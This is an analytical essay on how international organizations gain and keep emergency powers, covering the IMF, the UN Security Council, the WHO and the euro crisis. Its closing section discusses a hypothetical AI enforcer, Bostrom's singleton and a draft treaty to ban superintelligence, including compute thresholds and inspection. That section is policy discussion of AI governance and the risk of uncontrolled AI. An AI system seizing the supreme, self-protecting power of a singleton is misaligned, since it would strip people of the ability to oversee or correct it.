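The Flexible Credit Line, created in March 2009, lets a country with sound policies arrange a large loan in advance and draw on it if needed. The Fund judges the country's policies before approving the line and sets no further conditions when the country uses the money. Mexico took the first one, worth $47 billion, the following month. An earlier version had expired unused in 2003 under a sunset clause, and management had been working on a similar idea since 2006. The crisis created demand for the idea.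 But governments choose whether to apply, and the line gives the Fund little control over those that do.

In the Early Warning Exercise, the Fund and the Financial Stability Board look twice a year for unlikely events that could badly damage the world economy. The G20 asked for the exercise, although Bossone lists it among the initiatives the Fund introduced in its own October 2008 review. Officials who attended the presentations were generally satisfied, but some told the evaluation office that the results looked like "two reports stapled together". Officials also said the Fund had launched more such exercises than they could absorb.

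Financial-stability assessments examine whether a country's banks and regulators could cope with a shock. They began in 1999 as a voluntary program, and the United States had not completed one when the crisis started in its mortgage market. In November 2008 the G20's leaders promised that all their countries would take part. In September 2010 the IMF's Board made the assessments compulsory, at least every five years, for 25 countries and territories with large or highly connected financial sectors. It did this by treating the assessments as part of the surveillance that members already had to accept.

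This was the Fund's clearest gain in authority after 2008, and it required no treaty change. Like the IAEA's early measures after Iraq, it rested on a broader reading of an existing obligation. The Board lengthened the list to 29 in 2013 and has added to it since, without a comparable banking crisis to prompt it. The evaluation office wanted the Fund to go further, with yearly updates for the five to seven most important financial centers.

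The 2012 Integrated Surveillance Decision lets the Fund use its consultations with a government to discuss any policy that may significantly affect global stability and to suggest alternatives. Before the decision, these consultations were detailed but rarely covered how a government's policies affected other countries. The Fund's reports on the world economy covered those effects, but were not based on detailed talks with the governments responsible.

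The Fund still can't require a country to change its policies as long as the country is promoting its own stability. Suppose a large economy keeps interest rates very low to revive growth at home, and investors respond by moving large sums into Brazil and Turkey. The Fund may now raise this with the large economy's government and propose another policy, but the government can keep rates low if they suit the domestic economy.

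The Fund's management had wanted more. In October 2009 the ministers' committee asked the Fund to review its mandate. In papers written in 2010, staff pointed out that members' obligations were too weak for the role the Fund was supposed to play. A group of former finance ministers, central bank governors and Managing Directors called for new rules backed by sanctions. But rich countries didn't want outside obligations on their domestic policies, and emerging economies wanted more say in the Fund first. Management concluded that it could make progress only within the existing mandate. Bossone calls the resulting decision a compromise, and finds it helped that the text played down exchange rates, the subject that had caused the trouble with China.

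| Task | Who asked for it | New duty for members | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible Credit Line | Management, then the G20 | None | In use; Morocco's two-year line dates from April 2025 |
| Early Warning Exercise | The G20, building on the Fund's own plans | None | Hard to check, because ministers hear the results in private |
| Compulsory stability assessments | G20 leaders, then the Board | Yes, for those on the list | Assessment program in use |
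| Integrated Surveillance Decision | The ministers' committee and management | None | In force |

In July 2026 the IMF published technical papers from its assessment of Portugal's financial sector. In May the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had proposed ways to make fuller use of the 2012 decision. One was to include a section on cross-border effects, with estimates where possible, in every report on the most important economies. Such sections were evidently still not standard practice.

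### Money that members can take back

In 2013 more than two thirds of the Fund's credit capacity was borrowed. Loans to the Fund expire, while a member's quota is permanent unless the member leaves or agrees to reduce it. Borrowing therefore worked like a sunset clause, because members could shrink the Fund by declining to renew their loans.

In December 2010 the IMF's members agreed to replace much of its borrowing by doubling quotas, from about SDR 238 billion to SDR 477 billion, and to shift votes towards emerging economies. The package needed US approval, which Congress did not give until December 2015, and the quota increase took effect the following month. The delay had little to do with cost, because the US contribution to the IMF's standing credit line would fall as its quota rose. The United States would also keep its veto.

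The same thing is happening again. In December 2023 members approved a further 50% increase in quotas, which would mainly replace borrowed money and leave total resources about the same. In April 2025 the Fund's ministers postponed related work on redistributing quota shares, according to *IMFC Chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025) by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns for changes at the Fund and the World Bank. A year later the ministers agreed on general principles, including that reform should be "pragmatic, gradual, transparent, inclusive" (IMF, 2026). The US administration says it supports the 2023 increase, but Congress had still not approved it in October 2026.

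Governments have kept renewing their loans to the Fund, much as American presidents renew national emergencies. Borrowed money still makes up about half of the Fund's total resources. A sunset clause lets the lenders decide whether to continue, but so far they have chosen to leave most of the money with the Fund.

### A worked example of Higgs's conditions

The Fund can now lend about SDR 695 billion, or $940 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate. The table compares this with the Fund's earlier capacity and with rounded estimates of world output.

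| | 2007 | 2013 (peak) | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending capacity | $250 billion | $1,000 billion | $940 billion |
| World output | $58 trillion | $78 trillion | $125 trillion |
| Capacity as a share of output | 0.43% | 1.28% | 0.75% |

Higgs's first condition, a sudden and large expansion, is easy to satisfy. The Fund's capacity quadrupled within about five years.

His second is a large retrenchment. The Fund's capacity has fallen by only 6% in dollars, and that fall reflects a stronger dollar. In SDRs it has risen slightly, from about 650 billion to 695 billion. But as a share of world output, capacity has fallen by 0.53 percentage points after rising by 0.85, so more than 60% of the relative gain has gone. This happened because the world economy grew by 60% while members left the Fund's capacity roughly unchanged.

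The third condition is that capacity remains above the counterfactual trend. If capacity had kept pace with world output since 2007, it would now be about $540 billion, and the crisis would account for the other $400 billion. A lower trend is also plausible. Members completed a review of quotas in January 2008, eight months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and decided against a general increase, as they had in 2003. If they had kept refusing, capacity might still be about $250 billion, and the crisis would account for $690 billion. However, capacity was at a historic low in 2007, and members had raised quotas several times in earlier decades, so they might well have done so again without a crisis on this scale.

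The fourth condition concerns the future. If the Fund's capacity stays at $940 billion while world output grows by 5% a year in dollars, its capacity will fall back to 0.43% of world output in a little over 11 years, the same share as when people were calling the Fund irrelevant. The 2023 quota increase wouldn't prevent this, because it mostly replaces loans. Whether the ratchet would then have disappeared depends on the trend used for comparison, since the share would have fallen even further if members had never raised the original $250 billion.

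These calculations measure the Fund's size, but Higgs was mainly interested in authority. The four tasks in the earlier table fit his pattern less well, because members haven't formally abolished any of them. Three of the four added no new duties for members, so governments had little reason to abolish them.

### Climate lending after the pandemic

In August 2021 the Fund responded to COVID-19 with the largest issue of SDRs in its history, worth $650 billion. Most went to richer countries, which have the largest quotas and needed the help least. Some of them agreed to lend part of their share through the new Resilience and Sustainability Trust, which offers 20-year loans, much longer than the Fund's usual ones, for purposes such as addressing climate change and preparing for pandemics.

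The trust began operating in October 2022, according to a timeline in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Fund's Approach to Climate-Related Issues*. The Fund had already been involved in climate policy for several years. Its Managing Director issued a statement on the subject in November 2015, and the Board adopted a climate strategy in July 2021. The pandemic made the money available, and the Fund has lent it mainly for climate policies. Finland's government similarly used the suspension of its spending limits to pay for things that had little to do with the virus.

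The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Climate Change* (2026) reports strong and sustained demand for these loans, and governments told the evaluators that the loans helped them choose reforms and carry them out. But the reforms were less ambitious and the loans larger than the Fund had expected, and some of the measures were far outside its expertise. A borrower must have an ordinary Fund program running at the same time, which ties the trust to the Fund's traditional work. Some governments say this requirement deters countries that could use the money.

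Climate also spread through the Fund's annual consultations. *Surveillance*, a chapter of the same evaluation by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, found that the share of country reports covering climate materially peaked at almost 80% in 2021–22. The office used language models to classify passages in the reports, and counted a report if it contained at least five discussions of climate that went beyond a passing mention. Governments and staff mostly attributed this growth to demand from members, the Board and management. But staff also described internal incentives and pressure to mention climate, so this demand does not explain all of the growth.

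The Fund takes on such subjects if they are "macrocritical", meaning that they could significantly affect a country's economic stability. In its climate strategy, the Fund described managing the shift away from fossil fuels as macrocritical for almost every member, so the test can do little to limit the Fund's work or set its priorities. The sociological account of mission creep predicts this kind of growth.

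The evaluation office had raised this problem in 2024, in a study of how the Fund applies its mandate. It found that the Fund had not settled what counts as macrocritical, or how deeply and how often staff should cover newer subjects. It also found that the Fund did not coordinate or monitor the new work well enough. For example, the Fund "strongly encouraged" and "expected" its staff to discuss the climate policies of the 20 largest emitters, and the evaluators thought it unclear what those terms meant. They proposed a framework for choosing which subjects to pursue. The Board endorsed their recommendations, and the Fund has been putting them into practice through a wider review of its surveillance.

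### Washington's campaign to narrow the Fund

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, accused the Fund of mission creep in a speech in April 2025 and has repeated the charge since. A year later, in *Statement by Mr. Bessent* (2026), he told it to drop its work on international development, climate change, gender and social issues. According to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026), he said in October 2026 that the Fund should reduce lower-value work such as lending through the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, and that it had enough resources.

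The Fund's Independent Evaluation Office found that most governments want the Fund to do at least as much on climate as it has in the past five years. Members holding about a third of the quotas want it to do less, and the United States holds about half of that share. When the Board discussed the climate evaluation in May 2026, only "a few Directors" questioned whether climate work had crowded out the Fund's main tasks, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026).

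The Fund has cut back its climate coverage anyway. The share of country reports with material coverage of climate fell below 50% in 2025, after a slight decline over the previous two years. The share that linked climate to government budgets fell from about 53% to 28% in a single year. The Independent Evaluation Office attributes the 2025 drop to some governments giving climate lower priority, weaker signals from the Fund's leadership, and a push by management to cover such subjects more narrowly and less often. Management also proposed no growth in real terms in the administrative budget for the following year, which Bessent welcomed.

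Staff wrote less about climate because they saw that their managers and the United States, the Fund's largest shareholder, wanted them to. The members never voted to abandon the climate strategy. This mission creep in reverse is easier to undo than a formal repeal, because a later American administration could encourage staff to resume the work, although the Fund may have lost some of its climate specialists by then.

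Bessent's claim that the extra work harmed the Fund's core business has limited support. The evaluators found overspending in the early years and staff who felt rushed into subjects they didn't know well. But they found no significant crowding out overall and no meaningful effect on the quality of the Fund's other work. They now worry that the Fund will cut too far and lose the ability to provide services that members want. Critics may discount these findings because the evaluators' office is part of the Fund, though independent of its management. But the office has criticized the Fund before, as it did over the advice of 2010.

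The trust is still lending. In September 2026 the Board completed its first review of a loan program for Liberia, according to the IMF (2026). The evaluation cites staff projections that the money pledged should last until November 2030, when the current lending period ends.

Members also still turn to the Fund after new shocks. In October 2026, they called for more support for countries hurt by wars and high energy prices (Lawder 2026, *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks*). Such support is close to the Fund's original job and would require more lending, but not necessarily new powers.

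The United States wants the Fund to do more in one area, surveillance. Bessent has called for closer scrutiny of "non-market policies and practices and exchange rates" (IANS, *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*, 2026). The year before, he urged the Fund to examine how China's industrial policies contribute to trade imbalances and recommend corrections (Kitco, *Bessent urges IMF, World Bank to take tougher line on China*, 2025). His view of the Fund's core mission thus includes the kind of monitoring that broke down over China's currency after 2007. The Fund was due to finish its surveillance review before the October 2026 meetings (Bretton Woods Committee, *New from BWC*, 2026). At those meetings, Bessent said the Fund was making progress but risked being sidelined if it did not go further on imbalances.

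## Why some emergency powers stay and others are withdrawn

After 2009 the WHO kept its power to declare emergencies but had to use it more openly. The IMF's staff cut back their climate work without a vote by the members. Kreuder-Sonnen has a theory of why some powers that international bodies gain in a crisis last while others shrink. It deals with sudden expansions of authority, and its evidence comes from the UN Security Council, the WHO and the European Union.

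### Leaps in two directions

In accounts of mission creep, an organization's staff are at odds with its members and avoid trouble by moving slowly. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks an authority leap instead sets those who exercise the new authority, who may be officials, powerful governments or both, against those who have to obey it, usually weaker governments and private individuals. When the European Central Bank began buying the bonds of governments in trouble, for example, it came into conflict with the countries that had to cut spending and change their laws in return.

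A leap expands authority in two directions. Horizontally, a body takes over another institution's work, as when an executive starts making laws. Vertically, it overrides rights that normally protect the people or states it governs, such as a state's right to stay out of a treaty. Kreuder-Sonnen calls the result an emergency power only if its holders justify it, openly or by implication, as necessary against an exceptional threat.

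### Why reversal is harder between states

International bodies may hold on to emergency powers more firmly than governments do. They have no police to enforce their orders and need their strongest members to cooperate, so they are unlikely to take on a new power against those members' wishes. Those members then usually benefit from the power and have the votes to protect it. In the Security Council, for example, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that would withdraw a power.

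Voting rules also protect powers that members adopted informally. All 27 EU governments must agree to change the EU's treaties, so any one of them can block a treaty amendment that would abolish a crisis power. The same rule should make new powers hard to create, but governments can find ways around it in an emergency. In Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues' *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (2021), a collection of short essays, Markus Patberg notes that governments set up some euro crisis institutions outside EU law to avoid particular members' vetoes.

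International law is also easier to change by breaking it. Few courts can rule on an international body's actions, and a rule's meaning can shift with what states accept in practice. If a body oversteps its powers and most governments approve, lawyers can later cite the episode as evidence that the body had the power all along.

### When opponents win

In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), Kreuder-Sonnen tries to explain why organizations sometimes give up emergency powers. An international body works only while its members recognize its authority, so it must be able to justify its actions. Supporters of an emergency power argue that the danger makes it necessary and that it works, while opponents argue that it is unnecessary, ineffective or too harmful. The power lasts if supporters can persuade people that it is proportionate to the threat.

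Under this proportionality theory, the outcome of the argument depends more on outside events than on the speakers' rank or eloquence. In *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, an E-International Relations article about the book, Kreuder-Sonnen lists the conditions that help each side. Claims that emergency measures are necessary are more convincing when people see the crisis as intense and lasting, and claims that they work are more convincing when there are clear results. Complaints about harm are most convincing when the measures are intrusive and violate widely recognized individual rights.

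The book applies the theory to six cases.

| Emergency power | What helped supporters | What helped opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council law-making, from 2001 | Lasting fear of terrorism | Little, since the measures mainly limited states' freedom | The Council used the power again |
| Security Council blacklist, from 2002 | Fear of terrorism, which later faded | Listed people had no legal remedy | The Council added safeguards |
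| WHO response to SARS, 2003 | The epidemic ended within months | Little | Members wrote the powers into law |
| WHO response to swine flu, 2009 | Little | The disease was mild | The WHO accepted new procedures |
| Euro bailouts, from 2010 | Danger to the euro, and creditors' power | Harm to social and labor rights | Governments made the system permanent |
| European Central Bank lending, from 2010 | Danger to the euro, and calmer markets | A treaty ban on financing governments | The bank kept and extended the role |

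Kreuder-Sonnen classifies the blacklist and the swine flu response as rollbacks. But the Security Council can still blacklist people, and the WHO can still declare emergencies. The blacklist counts as a crisis ratchet because the Council ended up with more authority over individuals than it had before. The theory is therefore better at explaining how tightly members and courts restrict a new power than whether the power survives.

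### Two powers of the Security Council

The clearest test compares two powers that the UN Security Council adopted after the September 11 attacks, both with support from the same powerful states. Until then, the Council had dealt with particular conflicts and threats. It in effect began to legislate when it passed Resolution 1373, which imposed general rules on every state with no end date. The Council passed the resolution less than three weeks after the attacks, without public debate.

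The United States drafted most of the text and modeled it on its own counter-terrorism law, so it had to change almost nothing to comply. Less influential democracies had to tighten their security laws, and governments in some smaller developing countries used the new rules to suppress domestic opponents. Few diplomats objected at the time. Kreuder-Sonnen quotes Andrés Franco, the deputy ambassador of Colombia, which then had a seat on the Council: "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?"

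In 2004, the UN Security Council was preparing Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups. Many governments from the Non-Aligned Movement, along with others such as Brazil, objected that the UN Charter gave the Council no power to legislate and that one body should not both write the rules and enforce them. Supporters replied that such weapons in terrorists' hands were the greatest danger facing mankind, and they dismissed the legal concerns as "niceties". The objectors won a few changes to the wording. Ten years later, the Council used the power again in Resolution 2178, on people who travel abroad to join groups such as Islamic State, and hardly anyone outside universities protested.

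The UN Security Council's blacklist went differently. Under Resolution 1390 of 2002, governments had to freeze the assets of anyone a committee of Council members had listed as linked to al-Qaeda or the Taliban. Listed people had no hearing and no court to appeal to. In 2009 a Canadian judge compared their situation to that of the accused man in Franz Kafka's *The Trial*.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, could not sue the Council, so he sued the European Union, which had frozen his assets on the Council's orders. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the freeze because it violated his fundamental rights. The judgment did not bind the Council, but European governments now might have to choose between obeying the Council and obeying their own court.

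In 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list, and two years later it strengthened the post. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless the whole committee votes to keep it or a member refers the case to the full Council. The United States and most of the other permanent members had wanted to keep the original powers.

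The strongest states backed both powers, so their support alone can't explain the different outcomes. Kreuder-Sonnen points to two differences between the powers. The blacklist violated the rights of named individuals, while the legislation mostly limited the freedom of states. The timing also differed: the main fight over the legislation came in 2004, when fear of terrorism was still high, while the fight over the blacklist lasted from 2006 to 2012, as that fear was receding. With only one comparison, we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

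A third difference is that Kadi had a court that could hear his case, while the governments that opposed Resolution 1540 had nothing comparable. If access to a court decided the outcome, the violation of Kadi's rights mattered mainly because it gave judges a reason to rule against the blacklist, and public persuasion mattered less than the theory suggests. To separate the effect of courts from that of persuasion, a researcher would need a case in which an international body violated individual rights but no court could intervene.

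Heupel also thinks that persuasion is only part of the explanation. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 worked with respected organizations in the field and asked governments for the kind of reports they already wrote for other UN bodies. It also involved private groups and academics, and it did not punish governments that ignored their obligations. Some states failed to submit their reports for years. People have little reason to fight a power that its holder hardly enforces, so its survival may be weak evidence that they accept it.

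Heupel adds that accepting one such resolution is different from accepting a general right to legislate. By 2021 the Council had used the power only on terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign fighters, apart from follow-up resolutions. Its permanent members are at odds, but Heupel describes what remains as a reservoir of emergency powers that the Council could draw on if their interests coincide again.

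### The euro crisis

European courts did not restrain the emergency powers created during the euro crisis. In 2010 eurozone governments set up temporary funds to lend to members that could no longer borrow at affordable rates. They then created a permanent fund, the European Stability Mechanism, and amended the EU treaties to allow it, provided its loans carried strict conditions. Thomas Pringle, a member of the Irish parliament, challenged the fund in court. In 2012 the Court of Justice, which had ruled for Kadi, upheld the fund in the interest of the euro area's financial stability. It later approved the European Central Bank's plan to buy the bonds of governments in distress, largely deferring to the bank's expertise.

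The loan conditions severely curtailed individual rights. Kreuder-Sonnen's examples include lower minimum wages, weaker protection against dismissal, suspended collective bargaining agreements and cuts in public health care. Under a 2015 agreement, Greece's lenders could review and potentially veto its economic legislation. As the proportionality theory would predict, resistance was strong, but the system survived. Kreuder-Sonnen attributes its survival to the danger to the euro and the creditors' institutional power. But the Security Council comparison was supposed to rule out institutional power as the explanation. The theory also needs a way to predict when danger will outweigh rights, as it did here.

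The theory also assumes an audience that judges whether a power is proportionate, but Germans and Greeks judged the loans very differently. Koenig-Archibugi, in the same collection as Heupel, argues that most governments acted much as their own voters wanted. In a comparison of 24 countries, public support for spending cuts reliably predicted how far a government backed Germany's hard line. But in polls of Europeans as a whole, the most popular of four possible policies combined financial help for the worst-hit countries with more public spending, though it fell short of a majority. The creditor governments won partly because they controlled the money, and they answered to national voters.

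Some of these powers also ended. The lenders' control over Greece was tied to a loan agreement, and Greece's last loan program ended in August 2018, before Kreuder-Sonnen wrote in March 2019 that the Troika still held a veto over Greek legislation. The permanent fund remains and can impose conditions on the next borrower.

The political scientists Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier offer a rival account, arguing that European integration advances by "failing forward". In their account, governments with different interests agree only on the minimum needed to get through a crisis. The gaps they leave help to cause the next crisis, and they then fill some of those gaps, again doing no more than they must. For example, they created a common currency without common bank supervision or a fund to rescue governments, and had to add both once the euro was in danger. On this view, new powers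 last because governments would be worse off without them, even if nobody wins a public argument about proportionality.

The pandemic seems to fit this pattern. *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2021) reports that in 2020 EU governments agreed to a €750 billion recovery fund, financed by joint debt, and a €100 billion scheme to support the unemployed. They also let the European Stability Mechanism lend for health spending. But supporters could easily describe these measures as necessary, so the proportionality theory fits them too. The two theories' predictions differ more after a crisis has faded and opponents can show that a power did real harm. The proportionality theory then predicts new limits on the power, while failing forward predicts that governments will keep it if removing it would leave a gap.

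### What six cases can establish

Some of the conditions in Kreuder-Sonnen's theory are visible from the start. Anyone who read the blacklist rules in 2002 could have seen that they gave listed people no hearing. But nobody could have known then that fear of terrorism would recede by the time opponents made their case. A forecaster could have said that the blacklist was vulnerable, but not that the Council would give way. A proper test would rate each new power when a body adopts it, record the expected outcome, and compare it with the actual outcome some years later.

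Kreuder-Sonnen explained outcomes that were already known. The book concludes that its theory does exceptionally well against competing theories, which focus on state power and institutional design. But a simple guess that every emergency power lasts would be right in four of the six cases, by Kreuder-Sonnen's own count. If necessity, effectiveness and cost can each be high or low, there are eight possible combinations, more than six cases can cover. The cases also aren't fully independent, because the WHO's powers in 2009 came from rules that members had adopted after SARS.

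In a review of the book, Vabulas (2020) notes that a lasting power may just be a reform, as Posner and Vermeule suggested of stricter airport security. Vabulas also asks whether the theory mostly describes powerful states controlling international organizations. The blacklist is good evidence against that reading, because the Council added safeguards that its strongest members had not wanted. The other cases are less clear, since organizations rarely take on emergency powers without at least the consent of their strongest members.

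Kreuder-Sonnen chose cases in which authority had already leapt, to show that such leaps happen in very different organizations. Kreuder-Sonnen acknowledges that this choice strongly limits what we can learn from the cases about when leaps occur. To learn that, we would also need to examine crises in which organizations did nothing, which Vabulas calls "dogs that don't bark". Vabulas suggests building a comprehensive bank of cases.

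Selecting cases this way is less of a problem for studying what happens after a leap, as long as the list includes powers that soon disappeared. But short-lived powers are the easiest to overlook. Suppose 8 of 20 leaps lasted and the other 12 faded quickly. If researchers noticed all 8 that lasted but only 2 that faded, they would conclude that 80% of leaps last, when only 40% did.

In 2021, Kreuder-Sonnen and Jonathan White, who wrote a separate book on emergency politics in the EU, pointed out that Europe's migration crisis and the first months of COVID-19 had weakened cooperation between states instead of strengthening international bodies. It is still unclear why some crises empower organizations and others do not. The University of Jena's *Research Projects* page on Kreuder-Sonnen's work lists the conditions under which organizations resort to emergency politics as a subject of ongoing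 research.

### Seventy-five organizations in one pandemic

COVID-19 hit nearly every international organization at once, so researchers can compare responses without selecting only organizations already known to have expanded their authority. Debre and Dijkstra searched the websites of 75 major organizations for what they did between March and June 2020. They rated each organization's response from 0 (no response) to 5 (both new tasks and new policy instruments).

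| Response | Organizations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only statements | 22 | 29% |
| Existing tasks and instruments | 35 | 47% |
| New tasks or new instruments | 18 | 24% |

Fewer than a quarter of the international organizations expanded, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. The EU and the WHO were among those that did, which suggests that Kreuder-Sonnen's cases come from organizations unusually likely to grow in a crisis. The Security Council legislated less than three weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, but it did not declare COVID-19 a threat to international peace until July 1, 2020, almost four months after the WHO had called it a pandemic.

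Larger secretariats were more likely to expand. Debre and Dijkstra report that an organization with ten times the staff was 1.6 times as likely to respond in some way. Staff can move to urgent work and draft proposals while member governments are busy elsewhere, which fits explanations that focus on the agent. Expansion also seemed to depend on the number of COVID-19 cases among the members, but not on the organization's main policy field. Health and trade bodies were no more likely to expand than others once the researchers accounted for such differences.

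General-purpose organizations such as the EU expanded much more often than those with a specific task. Their odds of a stronger response were an estimated seven to nine times as high, although the small sample makes that figure imprecise. Formal authority had less effect than expected. Debre and Dijkstra measured this with the Measuring International Authority dataset, in which Hooghe, Marks and colleagues score how much authority members have delegated to each organization and how far they share decisions by voting. Neither overall score predicted expansion, but there was weak evidence that the power to propose policies did.

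These results are about activity more than authority. The IMF's new short-term credit lines counted as an expansion, for example, but they didn't give the Fund the right to give orders to any government. Large organizations probably also publish more about their work online, which could make them look more active than small ones. Because the study ended in June 2020, it can't show which of the 18 organizations kept their new tasks. Debre and Dijkstra expected early responses to shape later development, but testing that would require examining the same organizations again.

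Large secretariats may also help organizations survive. Debre and Dijkstra, in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, followed 150 organizations between 1815 and 2014 and found that secretariat size was the only significant predictor of whether an organization died. But this correlation may also arise because members give more staff to organizations they already want to keep.

### Members that leave or stop paying

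Kreuder-Sonnen's explanation for why international organizations keep emergency powers depends on powerful members continuing to want them. In the blacklist dispute, courts and weaker governments had to overcome resistance from the strongest states. Since 2025, the strongest member of many organizations has been pulling back. Voting rules that protect an organization's formal powers do little to protect its budget when a large contributor stops paying.

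On January 7, 2026, President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. According to the political science website Good Authority, only six were formal intergovernmental organizations, with a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. Leaving even six would be exceptional, because the country had never left more than two such organizations in a year.

Departures from international organizations have not become more common worldwide. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) uses a dataset of 488 exits since 1914, of which 387 were voluntary withdrawals. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain in their Good Authority article that the dataset covers 534 organizations and 198 countries up to 2022. In about two thirds of withdrawals, the government wanted to negotiate a change, and half of the countries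 that withdrew later returned. Governments were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members or when their power was declining.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that members don't leave powerful organizations more often, as we would expect if leaps of authority regularly provoked a backlash. Heinkelmann-Wild and Daßler suggest that whether authority drives members out depends on the kind of authority. When members share it by majority voting, those who keep losing votes have a reason to leave, but an independent body to which they delegate it may look for decisions that most of them can accept. The two effects could partly cancel out in an overall measure, although the evidence for either is not very consistent.

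*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a study of withdrawals between 1815 and 2014, found that individual departures did not generally raise the risk of an organization's death, but that the risk rose with the share of members leaving. Organizations tended to survive when the dominant power in a region left, and many of these powers later returned, often after reforms.

Members can weaken an organization without leaving it. By September 30, 2026, the United States owed the UN $4.26 billion, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). Of this, $1.31 billion was for the regular budget, about 1.7 times the country's annual charge. The rest was mostly for peacekeeping, and some of that debt exists because Congress in 1994 limited the country's share of peacekeeping costs to 25%, while the UN now charges it 26.15%. That August,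 the administration told Congress it planned to pay $850 million of the debt, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026).

The UN abolished about 2,900 posts on January 1, 2026, and its members cut the peacekeeping budget by 10% in July, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus. The Security Council kept its power to legislate and to blacklist people, but the UN has fewer staff to carry out what its members decide.

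American funding cuts don't seem to follow any judgment about which emergency powers were excessive. *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) found that the Great Lakes Fisheries Commission, which controls parasitic lampreys, kept about its usual American funding in fiscal year 2025, while many other little-known bodies did not. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) reports that two nonproliferation agencies face funding limits, even though the State Department had said that both directly advance American security.

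## Would an AI enforcer be given new tasks after each crisis?

The United States weakened several international bodies by no longer paying its share, even though their formal powers stayed the same. An AI enforcer might be harder to weaken this way, because some proposals would give it control over computer chips that its members need. No government has set up such an enforcer, so any forecast has to draw on both these proposals and the history of older bodies.

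### From singletons to inspectors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the most powerful version of an AI enforcer. His paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control such things as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world government or a superintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses humans at every kind of thinking. Bostrom imagines a machine that would use its enormous power for very few tasks. People would barely notice it in daily life, because it would act only as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as basic security.

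Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems that rival states can't solve separately, such as arms races. In a 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Sooner or later someone may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Protection might require very thorough policing and effective global governance. An enforcer created to deal with one black ball would be the obvious candidate to deal with the next, so its list of tasks could grow.

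Recent proposals rely on treaties and human inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban superintelligence, and includes the text of a possible treaty. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps, and would require approval and monitoring for training above 10²². Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Governments would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

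The draft doesn't put an AI system in charge, and for now it could hardly do so. Its drafters think nobody knows how to make an advanced AI system pursue the goals people want, and the treaty would ban any machine powerful enough to be Bostrom's enforcer. An agency that uses limited AI tools could start work at once, but Bostrom's enforcer would have to wait until researchers had learned how to control such a system's goals, which the ban is meant to give them time to do.

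### Who could change the mandate

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints, would track chips, inspect facilities and maintain the technical definitions.

| Change | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to training limits, cluster size or banned research | The Director-General | 30 days, unless the Council approves it |
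| Change to a technical definition or method | The technical body, subject to a veto by either Council member | Until someone changes it |
| Change to the agreement's purposes or structure | The Council, by consensus | Until the Council changes it |

The emergency power has the tightest limit, because either government can end a measure after 30 days by withholding its approval. Everything else is open-ended, since the agreement has unlimited duration. A conference reviews it every three years, but it stays in force without being renewed. The drafters chose this deliberately, and they argue that the need for consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. But consensus also makes it hard to remove a task, because once both governments have approved an amendment, either can keep it in force by refusing to repeal it.

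Parties outside the Council can only recommend amendments, which take effect as soon as the Council agrees to them, so Brazil, for instance, could be bound by a new rule it had opposed. It could leave on 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. If credible evidence later showed it was working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack the facilities.

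The treaty pursues a narrow aim by broad means. The fifteen articles described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cover chip factories, researchers, whistleblowers and military action, among other things. These means might have to widen even without a crisis. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to a third every year. If the research ban failed to stop this, the size above which clusters are monitored would also have to fall to a third each year to keep the same level of protection. Starting from 16 H100 chips, this limit would fall below a single chip within three years and reach the level of a home computer within about five, since MIRI puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware. The drafters don't want anyone to monitor home computers, and they give this as a reason to restrict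 research.

The research ban could widen too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) builds on the same draft and takes no position on where the boundary of banned research should lie. It suggests that governments may also want to prohibit research that endangers verification, such as methods of training AI systems on computers in scattered locations. The ban's scope would then depend partly on how inspectors work as well as on how dangerous the research is, so a new inspection method could bring new subjects under the ban.

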